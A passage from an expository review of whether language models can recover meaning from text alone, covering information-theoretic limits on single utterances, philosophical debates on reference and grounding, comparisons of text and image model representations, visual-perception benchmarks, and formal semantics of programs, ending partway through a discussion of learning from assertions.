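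The theorem is therefore a precise version of step 1 of the argument, that words carry only part of what people mean. It supports step 2 much less, because a learner that must infer the table from the words could fall well below the ceiling, and the theorem doesn't show how far. William Merrill and colleagues had earlier proved a limit on learning itself, but for a different notion of meaning that suits programs better than conversation.

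### How close real models come

Cheng and Cotterell tested the theorem on three kinds of data. The first was a set of six small artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen words. Ten of the words each have one meaning, which is the same in every context. The meanings of the other five depend on the context, and someone who doesn't know the context learns nothing from them. The languages differ only in how often speakers use the ten fixed words, from never to always.

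A small neural network learned to guess the meaning from the word, and its accuracy stayed below the ceiling in all six languages, as the proof requires. The size of the gap is more useful to know. When speakers use plain words 40% of the time, the best possible guesser is right 46% of the time, because one in ten of the remaining guesses is right by luck. The ceiling for that language is about 66%. At the two extremes, where the words reveal nothing or everything, the ceiling equals the best guesser's accuracy.

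To test real language, they used Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can infer. Someone can ask a friend "have chewing gum?" and leave out "you". The researchers took 904,996 television subtitles that each contained exactly one of twelve pronouns, written or dropped. Speakers had dropped it in 20.3%. A rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85% of the time. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling on accuracy as 94% in their text and 93% in their figure. Six models, three of them trained on images as well as text, did not do considerably better than the rule.

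The headline figures make the models look closer to the ceiling than they were, because most of the subtitles contained the answer. If the rule gets every written pronoun right, it must be right on only about 26% of the dropped ones, while the ceiling for those is 65 to 70%. So the theorem doesn't explain why the models did so badly. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that a subtitle carries little information about its missing pronoun and that viewers infer it from the picture and the social situation. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving a model the picture, or even the previous line of dialogue.

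The 94% ceiling may also be too low, because the researchers calculated it by sorting the subtitles into thirteen forms, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, and ignoring the other words. Those words can help, since a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". A listener who uses the whole sentence is less uncertain than one who knows only the form, and could in principle beat the ceiling.

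The third test used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. The speaker describes one of them, perhaps as "darkish red", and the listener clicks on a chip. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, then asked the models to recover the colour from the description alone. An answer counted as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the true colour, on scales that run from 0 to 1. They estimated a ceiling of 70% on accuracy, and every model scored below it.

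The models had a harder task than the human listener, who only had to pick one chip out of three, which takes at most 1.6 bits of information. "Darkish red" is a good description if the other chips are green and blue, and a speaker who can see them has no reason to say more. Without the chips, the same words cover a region of colours.

The 70% ceiling for colours is also less secure than the ceilings for pronouns and artificial words. Colours vary continuously, so they need a second theorem, and its proof has a gap. Cheng and Cotterell pick reference colours that are at least 0.4 apart and replace every real colour with the nearest reference. They then assume that any answer within 0.2 of the true colour has the same nearest reference. But if the true colour lies almost halfway between two references, an answer very close to it can be nearer to the other reference. The 70% is therefore an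 estimate, not a proven limit. The theorem for a finite list of meanings doesn't have this problem.

The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Cheng and Cotterell think it plausible that the strongest models would come closer to the ceilings. The gap on dropped pronouns is large enough to allow considerable improvement.

### What surrounds the utterance

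The theorem is about one utterance stripped of everything around it. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, but a corpus preserves much of it. If T is the surrounding text and S is the part of the situation that nobody wrote down, the contribution of context splits again:

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;S|U,T)

If a novelist writes out the question about tea before the answer "yes", the text supplies the 2 missing bits, and a reader understands the answer as well as someone in the kitchen. But if the woman says "yes" to a friend who silently holds up a teapot, and a recording catches only the word, someone reading the transcript has only a 25% chance of guessing what she meant. Seeing the teapot would have supplied both bits. The experiments don't estimate how common each case is in training text. The theorem still applies if a whole document counts as the utterance,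 but the ceiling rises the more the document makes clear.

A deployed model can also respond with a question, such as "Yes to what?" That question has four possible answers in this example, and the reply would supply the 2 missing bits. People often repair misunderstandings this way, but Cheng and Cotterell leave conversations of more than one turn out of their analysis. Asking works only if the model detects that information is missing, which the simple rule for Mandarin pronouns never does because it guesses "I" every time.

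The limit on what a single utterance can reveal also doesn't show whether LeCun's complaint about common sense is right. Perhaps no text records whether one particular woman wanted tea, but many texts mention that people drink it hot.

### Meaning as a web of relations

The most direct reply to the octopus argument rejects its definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, observe that many meaningful words and phrases refer to no object. Nobody on an island could pick out an object for "justice" or "aphid-sized accordion". Even concrete words are less tied to objects than they seem. A country could print its postage stamps on clear glass, make them larger than a house or keep them entirely online, so nobody could learn what a stamp is from a collection of stamps alone.

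What people do with a stamp stays the same. They pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of a concept lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card, because the concept of payment had changed and the concept of a stamp changed with it. On this view, a model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters has learned part of what "stamp" means.

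Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal these relations because human concepts produced the text, just as people can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's motion because gravity produced that motion. They also cite a result about physical systems, that a record of one quantity over time sometimes reveals the whole system. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity. A single reading of the position leaves the velocity unknown, but two readings a moment apart give both.

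This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that because an utterance loses information, a corpus loses the same information. But even unlimited position readings wouldn't reveal the pendulum's colour, because colour doesn't affect how it swings. Similarly, text can reveal only features of the world that affect what people write, and Piantadosi and Hill claim only that some properties of meaning could be inferred this way. They treat reference, the link from a word to a thing, as one optional part of a concept's role. They grant that the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like. But people who had never heard of H₂O also lacked part of the modern concept of water, and they still meant something by "water".

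Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that relations among concepts are enough only for words such as "and" and "or", which only connect statements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say the theory applies most naturally to logical words. Most other words are about things, and a learner who knows only how they relate to one another is like the reader of Harnad's dictionary, who is led from words to more words. If a text reveals only that A is larger than B and B is larger than C, the letters could stand for planets, dogs or debts.

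The more relations a word has to other words, the fewer things it can refer to. A coconut grows on a palm, has a hard shell, holds a liquid and can injure someone when it falls, and few other things fit all of that. Piantadosi and Hill believe the right relations can determine what a word refers to. Their critics deny that relations alone can ever do this. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position in between, that relations between words are meaningful, but only because people's dealings with the world left those relations in the language. This disagreement matters less than it seems for the limits of text, because a learner that had narrowed "coconut" down to a few candidates could already answer most questions about coconuts put to it in words.

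Evidence from inside the models doesn't settle the philosophical dispute either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a match between a model's internal states and some feature of the world doesn't show that the model represents that feature, since two models can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey, before the current generation of models, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

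The two camps also disagree about intentions. Piantadosi and Hill say that a model's words come from structured internal states and so express them, which is one way of intending something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that nothing inside a model determines which kind of bat its output is about, because it encodes the letters b-a-t identically for both kinds. This is true of the numbers that enter the model, but later stages of processing mix in the surrounding words, and training pushes the model towards representations that depend on context, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain. The internal state for "bat" after "cave" and "wings" differs from the one after "pitcher". Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection has more force where the surrounding text leaves both readings open, because Sita would still have one of them in mind and a model might not.

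### Reference without a body

Others accept that meaning needs a link to the world but deny that the speaker must have made the link personally. Most people who use the name "Peano" have never met the mathematician, and some have only false beliefs about him, but they still refer to him because they learned the name from people who used it to refer to him. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that language models take words from the same community and so can refer in the same way. Koch makes a similar case from the causal theory of reference in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, but Green calls that strategy needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*.

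Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name takes an intention to borrow it. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since few people could describe it, and they see no clear argument either that a model has one or that it lacks one. Even if a model borrows its words from the community, the community's usage doesn't settle which sense of "bat" the model means in an ambiguous sentence, because the community uses the word in both senses.

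Coelho Mollo and Millière set out conditions for reference and argue that a model without a body can meet them. In the theories they draw on, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because it carries that information. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they do. If an optical illusion makes such a cell respond where there is no edge, the response is an error because evolution selected the cell for responding to edges.

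A language model learns about coconuts indirectly, from the writing of people who saw them. Most people learn about enriched uranium just as indirectly, and their thoughts are still about uranium. It is harder to find a training history that gives a model's internal states the function of tracking facts, because pretraining rewards only next-token prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can provide one. When human raters prefer factually accurate answers, training favours internal states that track the facts, and tracking them becomes the function of those states.

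They add, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently if it represents the situation being described. They cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered one piece in that record, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

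Only the argument from pretraining helps a strictly text-only model, because human ratings come from outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect that argument to hold only in limited domains, and Othello, with its fixed rules and small board, is much tidier than ordinary conversation. So their case is strongest for products such as ChatGPT, which step 2 doesn't cover. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* also argues that their idea of reference is too limited, because much of what people refer to is established over a whole passage, not word by word.

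Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a camera would solve the problem either. A system that links the word "coconut" to a photograph has connected one set of internal numbers to another, but this doesn't explain what either set is about. They conclude that images and a robot body are each neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if a comparatively minor stage of training determined whether a model's words are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being about something is separate from being capable, since many simple animals have internal states that are about the world, and a very capable system might have none.

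Their own thought experiment shows that reference is separate from ability. Suppose someone filled a model with random numbers that happened to match those of a trained model exactly. On their account, its words would refer to nothing, because the numbers have no history, yet it would respond to every prompt just as the trained model does. Reference in this sense therefore can't explain why a model fails at a physical task or why it does better on code.

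Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, use a notion of grounding that does affect abilities. For them, symbols get their meaning from consistent links to something outside the symbols, and an agent learns about cause and effect by acting and observing what happens. A program on a server can do this without a body, by writing a file, running code or selling software and finding out each time whether it succeeded. They concede that a good feel for the physical world may require a body, but they deny that intelligence requires such a feel. LeCun would not accept that intelligence can do without it, since physical common sense is one of the main things he says the models lack.

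## What a large body of text recovers about the perceived world

One utterance can leave out a great deal, as the overheard "yes" did, but a model trains on trillions of words, and many of the sentences they form describe the same world and so constrain one another. This bears on step 2 of the argument, that a learner that sees only words cannot recover the rest of what people experience. For example, five animals of different sizes have 120 possible orders from smallest to largest, so someone who knows nothing about them is missing log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits. A sentence such as "the fox is bigger than the rabbit" supplies at most 1 bit. Yet seven well-chosen sentences of this kind fix the whole order, including the order of pairs that no sentence compares.

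More text helps much less if every writer leaves out the same comparison because it seems too obvious to mention. Comparisons also never reveal absolute size, because they would all still be true if the five animals were twice as big. To learn that a fox is about 40 centimetres tall at the shoulder, a reader needs at least one measurement linked to the words. So step 2 could be right about some properties of the world and wrong about others.

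### Text as a projection of the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known argument against step 2 in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". To predict the next word accurately, a network has to compress its training text very well, and he thinks it can do that only by representing whatever produced the text, including people, their motives and their situations.

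Ilya Sutskever's example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the murderer, and the next word is the name. A model that has followed the clues will give that name a higher probability than one that hasn't, so pretraining rewards following the clues. The example shows why prediction can require more than grammar. It doesn't show that training will teach a model to follow the clues, because a model could also do fairly well by memorising endings or favouring the least likely suspect.

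In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever says that a text-only network has never seen "a single photon", yet it will answer that red is more like orange than like blue. Visual information, he says, "slowly leaks in through text". He calls the relation between text and vision an "exchange rate". A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime and so badly needs eyes, while a network that trains on trillions of words can make up for much of what it can't see.

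In the same answer, he granted that vision teaches a network things that text does not capture, which is hard to reconcile with an exchange rate between text and images. More text can replace a picture when a fact appears in text only rarely, but not when the fact never appears and nothing in the text implies it. Sutskever and LeCun could therefore agree on what text can teach a model about colour and still disagree on whether it can teach one how to pick up a cup.

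### Relations between colours, and which colour is which

Abdou and colleagues (2021) had already tested the colour claim on much smaller text-only models in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They compared the distances between colour words in the models' internal states with the distances between the colours themselves, in a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In a footnote, the researchers called a complete match "rather unlikely" because much besides perception affects how people use colour words.

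A learner could have all these distances right and still not know which colour is which. If it knows only the distances between eight evenly spaced hues on a circle, it could rotate the circle by any of eight steps, or flip it and then rotate it, without changing any distance. That makes 16 possible arrangements, so the learner is missing 4 bits. Showing it one patch labelled "red" leaves two arrangements, which are mirror images of each other. A second labelled patch determines which one is correct, as long as it isn't directly opposite the first. The learner therefore needs two examples to place all eight words, compared with at least seven if it didn't know the distances.

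Real colours are less symmetrical than this. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and text mentions such differences. So the relations among real colours probably fit fewer than 16 arrangements.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether language models could use relations this way. They showed each model small grids typed out in text, each with one marked cell and a word such as "left", then tested it on related words it had seen no examples of, such as "right". They did the same with colours written as numerical codes. The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, placed several of the untaught words correctly.

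A model might do this because its training text from the web contained similar grids or colour codes, so Patel and Pavlick included two controls. In one they rotated the world, which paired every word with an unfamiliar place but kept the relations between words the same. In the other they scrambled the pairing between words and places, which destroyed the relations. A model that relied on memorised pairings should fail in both. The large model handled the rotated worlds but did much worse in the scrambled ones, which is consistent with using the relations.

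Text also contains some of the links between words and physical measurements. Web pages pair colour names with the numerical codes that screens use, and physics textbooks give the wavelengths of red and blue light. A model trained only on text could therefore plausibly name the colour of a tomato from the readings of a simple colour sensor.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that simple counts of which words occur near one another contain a rough map of many facts, from social relations to geography. A researcher who finds a map of cities in a network's internal states may therefore be looking at something that was in the data from the start. This weakens claims that the network worked the map out, but it supports the case against step 2, because counting can recover part of the map only if the text contains that part.

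### Comparing text models with image models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) predicts that networks trained on text and networks trained on photographs will come to represent the world in similar ways, because text and photographs are both projections of the same world. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for a few, so networks should settle on the same one as they grow and take on more tasks. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall.

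Huh and colleagues compared image-only models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image-only model placed nearest to it. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language model placed nearest, and then they counted how many picture-caption pairs were on both lists. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image models.

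They also cite two more practical results. Jack Merullo and colleagues connected an image model to a language model with a single linear map, about the simplest link possible, and the pair could caption pictures and answer questions about them. Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues asked text-only models to write programs that draw things, and the drawings were good enough to train a decent vision system. The linear map links language to pictures, as the labelled patches do in the colour example, and it works only because the relations learned by the two models already match fairly well.

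Touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not its colours, Huh and colleagues note, so two networks may never converge fully if their inputs carry different information. The newest criticism is that they have converged only roughly. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more items to choose from:

| Neighbours counted | Items to choose from | Share of neighbours in common |
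|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15 million | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1,024 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 15 million | 0.1% |

In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions of items, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Two models of the same kind still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections, so having more items to choose from doesn't fully explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between text and image models stayed steady at every size, because the two kinds of model form similar broad categories but order the items within them differently.

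Koepke and colleagues also found that the upward trend levels off. Recent language models that beat the original study's best ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge are no closer to image models. They describe a different problem raised by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures of overall similarity rise with network size, and when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared. Agreement about which items are near neighbours survived, but Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is itself a coarse measure.

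Short captions leave out most of a picture, which may have limited how well language models agreed with image models. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then leveled off. It reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between two image models on a measure dominated by coarse structure, but only 51% to 58% on a measure of the full ordering.

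This is strong evidence against the claim that all networks are converging on one shared representation. It is weaker evidence for step 2, because a language model that sorts cars by make may still represent their pose and could answer a question about it. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently, not that one of them lacks it.

Experiments with prompts suggest that text-only models contain more visual detail than their internal states show after reading a caption once. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked text-only models from the Qwen3 family to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. Each model then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers compared its internal states as it wrote with those of an image-only model and a sound-only model. After the prompt to see, the states resembled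 the image model's more and the sound model's less. The prompt to hear had the opposite effect.

One caption read only "Nasi goreng Pattaya". When the model was not prompted to see the dish, it wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With that prompt, it described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other plates of food. Wang and colleagues tested whether any visual words would work as well by adding ten random ones to each caption. The resemblance to the image model fell, so the added detail has to suit the scene.

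The practical gain was small. A text-only model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures, using only captions written by another model. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%, or 55 more correct answers. Wang and colleagues also counted neighbours among only about a thousand items, so Koepke and colleagues' point about coarse agreement applies to their counts too.

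### Properties that text conveys poorly

Asking models direct questions can show which properties they miss. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models from OpenAI and Google rated 4,442 words. The models came closest to people on properties that don't involve the senses or the body, as Wang and colleagues also report. They were further from people on sensory properties, and furthest on properties related to movement, such as how much an action involves the hands or feet. Models also trained on images did better on the visual properties. These results fit LeCun's view, and fit the roboticists' even better. But the models were finished chat products, so the study is only indirect evidence about what models learn from text alone.

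Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a more direct comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions, without pictures, about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin. Another asks whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than the hips when the hands are behind the back. Some of the models they tested came in pairs, with a text-only model and a version of it trained further on images.

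| Who answered | Questions about sight | Questions about other senses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2-72B, trained on text | 52.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, the same model trained further on images | 54.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best overall | 60.0% | 91.6% |

Across four such pairs, training on images added an average of only 2.3 percentage points. If these models did badly because they lacked visual input, images should have helped more. Yang and colleagues suspect that captioned pictures teach only surface features, not how things move or what happens when someone handles them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison within each pair is still informative.

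The models did surprisingly well on the other senses, given how few words English has for smells, probably because the questions differ. To say which of eggplant, rose tea, carrot and potato smells strongest, a model needs a fact that many people have written down. The visual questions often ask about a change, such as which way the opening faces in the bottom half of a figure 3 cut horizontally through the middle. The answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose up. Almost nobody writes such things down, because anyone who needs to know can picture or draw them.

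Text can still teach some of this. When Yang and colleagues trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, on some of their written questions and answers, its score on the rest rose from 58% to 79%. On the three hardest groups, which involve shapes, symbols and the body, its score rose from below 50% to about 67%, while people scored 91%. The same training didn't significantly improve the Qwen2 models. Part of the shortfall therefore came from a lack of practice, but text didn't close the gap in spatial reasoning for these models.

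### What people born blind learn from talk

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison to language models, because they learn about appearance without seeing it. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to rank animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Yang and colleagues, and Xie and Alanwar, cite the study when discussing what language models could learn without senses.

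Kim, Elli and Bedny tested whether blind people's knowledge of how animals look comes from remembering what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey. They measured which properties sighted people find easiest to put into words. Colour was the easiest, yet blind and sighted participants disagreed about it most. The pattern of disagreements suggested that the blind participants mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are mammals can work out that they have fur. Colour is harder to infer, since knowing that a polar bear is a bear would suggest the wrong colour.

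This supports Sutskever's view more than it supports step 2, because it shows people working out visual facts that nobody told them. But blind people learn from more than text. They can run their hands over a dog or a toy elephant, judge an animal's size from the sound of its steps, and ask questions. Touch alone could account for much of what they know about shape and texture. The study therefore shows that a person can learn a lot about appearance without sight, but not that words alone would have been enough.

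Colour makes a cleaner comparison because only sight reveals it, and the blind participants differed most from the sighted on colour. Language models seem to have the opposite difficulty. In Yang and colleagues' tests, they did better on questions about colour than on other visual questions, and worst on spatial ones. This is likely because "flamingos are pink" appears thousands of times in a model's training text, while a blind person has heard it a few times and has little reason to remember it. Blind people also learn about space by moving through it.

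### When the model gets the picture

Pictures can teach a model about the world during training, or show it the case in question when it answers. Sutskever recalled an example of the second, in which GPT-4 solved perhaps 20% of the problems in an American high-school mathematics contest from the text alone, and 40% when it could also use the diagrams. A model without the diagram is missing part of the question, so its failure is not evidence of what it did or didn't learn from text.

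*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong, and at least three of four people had to solve the original question in each group of four variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly miscounts and mistakes about position or direction.

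That figure depends partly on the mix of questions in the test. Since 58% of the questions had pictures, a model that made mistakes at random would still make most of them on those questions. But wrong answers were also at least about twice as common on questions with pictures as on those without. On a larger set of candidate questions, people, by contrast, did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and language (76% to 77%).

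These errors, like the ones about distance and orientation that Fei-Fei Li cited, are not evidence that text leaves too much out, because the models had also trained on images and the mugs were visible in the pictures. Extra reasoning did little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for getting every variant right every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. One explanation is that reasoning can only use what an earlier stage has extracted from the picture, so it can't recover the number of mugs if that stage loses it.

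Another explanation is that the model has the visual information but gives it too little weight. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models pictures and text that contradicted each other, and many of the answers copied the text. This underweighting might be a drawback of building on language, since such models have usually been trained on far more text than images. It would still be a fault in how developers combine the two kinds of input, not a limit on what words can convey.

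The weakness is also shrinking quickly in at least one case. On the same strict score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 73.9% on vision, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 90.2%, about the same as its 88.9% on reasoning and language. Other leading models still do much worse on vision than on reasoning and language. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 62.4% and 83.3%, respectively.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three people had answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%, even though one correct answer in three tries counted as a success, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. The researchers had removed questions that were easy for models, so the scores don't describe everyday performance. They also caution that a wrong answer doesn't show why a model failed. Some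 models, for instance, received shrunken pictures, which may have lost fine detail.

On questions about colour, the eight models scored between 25.6% and 69.2%. All of them could probably have identified red as closer to orange than to blue. But learning all the relations between colours from text doesn't enable a model to name the colour of a particular object in a photograph, perhaps in poor light. To find out how much of the failure comes from image processing, researchers could ask each question twice, once with the picture and once with a written list of the objects in it, their positions and their measured colours. A model that succeeded only with the list would have trouble processing images rather than understanding colour words.

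## Why a program's text fixes what it does

Step 3 of the argument is that a program's text and the rules of its language together fix what the program does. Take four lines of Python:

```
x = 3
y = x + 2
x = 10
print(y)
```

The program prints 5. Someone who read the lines as algebra would find a contradiction, because x can't be both 3 and 10. In a spreadsheet, where a formula updates whenever its inputs change, y would be 12. The four lines therefore have at least three interpretations, and Python's rules are needed to determine that the result is 5.

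### Running a program by its rules

A formal semantics is a set of explicit rules that assign every valid expression of a language its value or effect. This program needs five of them:

- A number has itself as its value.
- A variable has the value currently stored under its name.
- The value of a sum is the sum of the values of its parts.
- To run an assignment such as `y = x + 2`, work out the value of the right-hand side, then store it under the name on the left, replacing whatever was there.
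- To run `print(y)`, work out the value of y and output it.

| Line | What the rules do | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 3` | store 3 under x | x is 3 |
| `y = x + 2` | replace x with 3, add 2, store 5 under y | x is 3, y is 5 |
| `x = 10` | replace the 3 under x with 10 | x is 10, y is 5 |
| `print(y)` | look up y and output 5 | x is 10, y is 5 |

The third line doesn't change y because the computer stored the number 5 under y, not the formula. A record like this table is called a trace. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) treats the meaning of a program as the collection of all its traces, one for each possible input. The four-line program takes no input, so it has only one trace.

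No step calls for judgement, so a computer and a student with a pencil will both get 5 if they follow the rules. The programmer may have expected y to change with x, as it would in a spreadsheet, but the program will still print 5 because the computer runs the standing meaning of the code, not the meaning she intended. Bender and Koller say the distinction between the two matters less for programming languages because people designed those languages to be unambiguous and fairly insensitive to the situation.

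### A sentence with two readings

"Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, can mean that Frank swung the briefcase or that the boy was carrying it. English grammar allows both, because "with the briefcase" can attach to "hit" or to "the boy". Someone who has only the sentence, and finds the two meanings equally likely, lacks 1 bit of information that anyone who saw the incident has.

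Programming languages face the same problem of attachment, and their designers solve it by decree. The expression `2 + 3 * 4` could be 20 or 14, and the rule that multiplication comes first makes it 14. A harder case comes from the language C:

```
if (a) if (b) f(); else g();
```

In the C statement `if (a) if (b) f(); else g();`, the `else` could belong to either `if`. When `a` is false, the program runs `g` under one grouping and does nothing under the other. C's rule attaches an `else` to the nearest `if` that doesn't already have one, so the program does nothing. The language's designers had to choose a rule because a computer can't use the surrounding situation to tell which grouping makes sense.

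English could have a rule like this. If "with" always attached to the nearest noun, "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" would always mean that the boy had the briefcase, and people who meant otherwise would say "Frank used the briefcase to hit the boy." Speakers manage without the rule because listeners can usually tell from the situation which meaning is intended.

### Java without a compiler

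A text-only model is given a program's text but not the rules for running it. Bender and Koller used this to sharpen their octopus argument. They imagined training a language model of any type, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The training data includes no compiler (the software that turns Java into something a machine can run) and doesn't pair any program with sample inputs and outputs. The model is then given a program and asked for that program's output.

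Bender and Koller call it ridiculous and unfair to test a model trained on Java code by asking it to execute Java, and that unfairness is their point. They say a system that has learned what Java means can execute it, but nothing in the training data shows how. In their English version of the test, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

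The obvious objection is that GitHub is full of clues about what programs do. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether the main code works, and these contain assertions such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`. In Python, this line stops the program with an error if the two sides aren't equal. Programmers fix or delete assertions that fail, so most published ones are true. A model trained to predict the token after `==` would do better if it could work out what `add` returns. A single assertion that y equals 5, placed after the third line of the example program, would be enough to rule out the spreadsheet reading.

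Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from code that includes unit tests. But they argue that its human developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. Whether this counts as grounding is a matter of definition and doesn't affect what models can learn from real text, which already includes the tests. The claim that somebody must equip the learner is more interesting because researchers can check it.

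### What a learner could get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the dispute into a mathematical question. They gave an imaginary learner an "assertion oracle", which takes any two expressions and any program they could appear in, and correctly answers whether they have the same value there. The oracle provides far more information than GitHub, which contains only the assertions that people happened to write. So if a learner fails even with the oracle, assertions in a corpus can't be enough for it.

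The learner works in two stages. It first takes an expression, queries the oracle a finite number of times, and writes down a representation. A separate procedure, which cannot query the oracle, then receives the representations of two expressions, along with a program in which both could appear, and has to decide whether they have the same value there. The learner "emulates" the meaning only if this procedure is always right. It must do this for every language in some class without being told which one it faces.

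A learner can meet this standard for arithmetic by knowing which expressions are equal, such as `2+6` and `4+4`, without connecting them to eight of anything. But it must not make any mistakes.

Merrill and colleagues' first theorem covers languages with strong transparency, in which each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Arithmetic without variables is like this. `2+6` is worth 8 on its own and 8 at the start of `2+6+4`. (In `2+6*3` the same characters appear, but they don't form an expression, because the multiplication comes first.)

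For any such language, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and check whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first match and records that string's position. If the list begins 0, 1, 2 and so on, the learner stops at 8, the ninth string, for both `2+6` and `4+4`, and at 9, the tenth string, for `2+7`. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they have the same position. The search always ends, since the target is itself on the list and equals itself. Strong transparency guarantees that the result of each check holds in every program.

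The method is impractical because, in a language with 50 characters, a 20-character expression with no shorter equivalent could take about 10³⁴ questions. The theorem shows that assertions contain enough information to recover which expressions are equal, but not that anyone could collect enough of them.

### One unknown number

Almost no real programs are written in a strongly transparent language. In the four-line example, `x + 2` equals 5 on the second line and would equal 12 after the third. The definition forbids even a variable used only inside one function, as Merrill and colleagues note, so a language that meets it is something like a pocket calculator.

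Their second theorem concerns a family of languages that they built from Python. Each language is ordinary Python with one extra constant, M, whose value the learner doesn't know. M may be any whole number, or infinity. A typical program is:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

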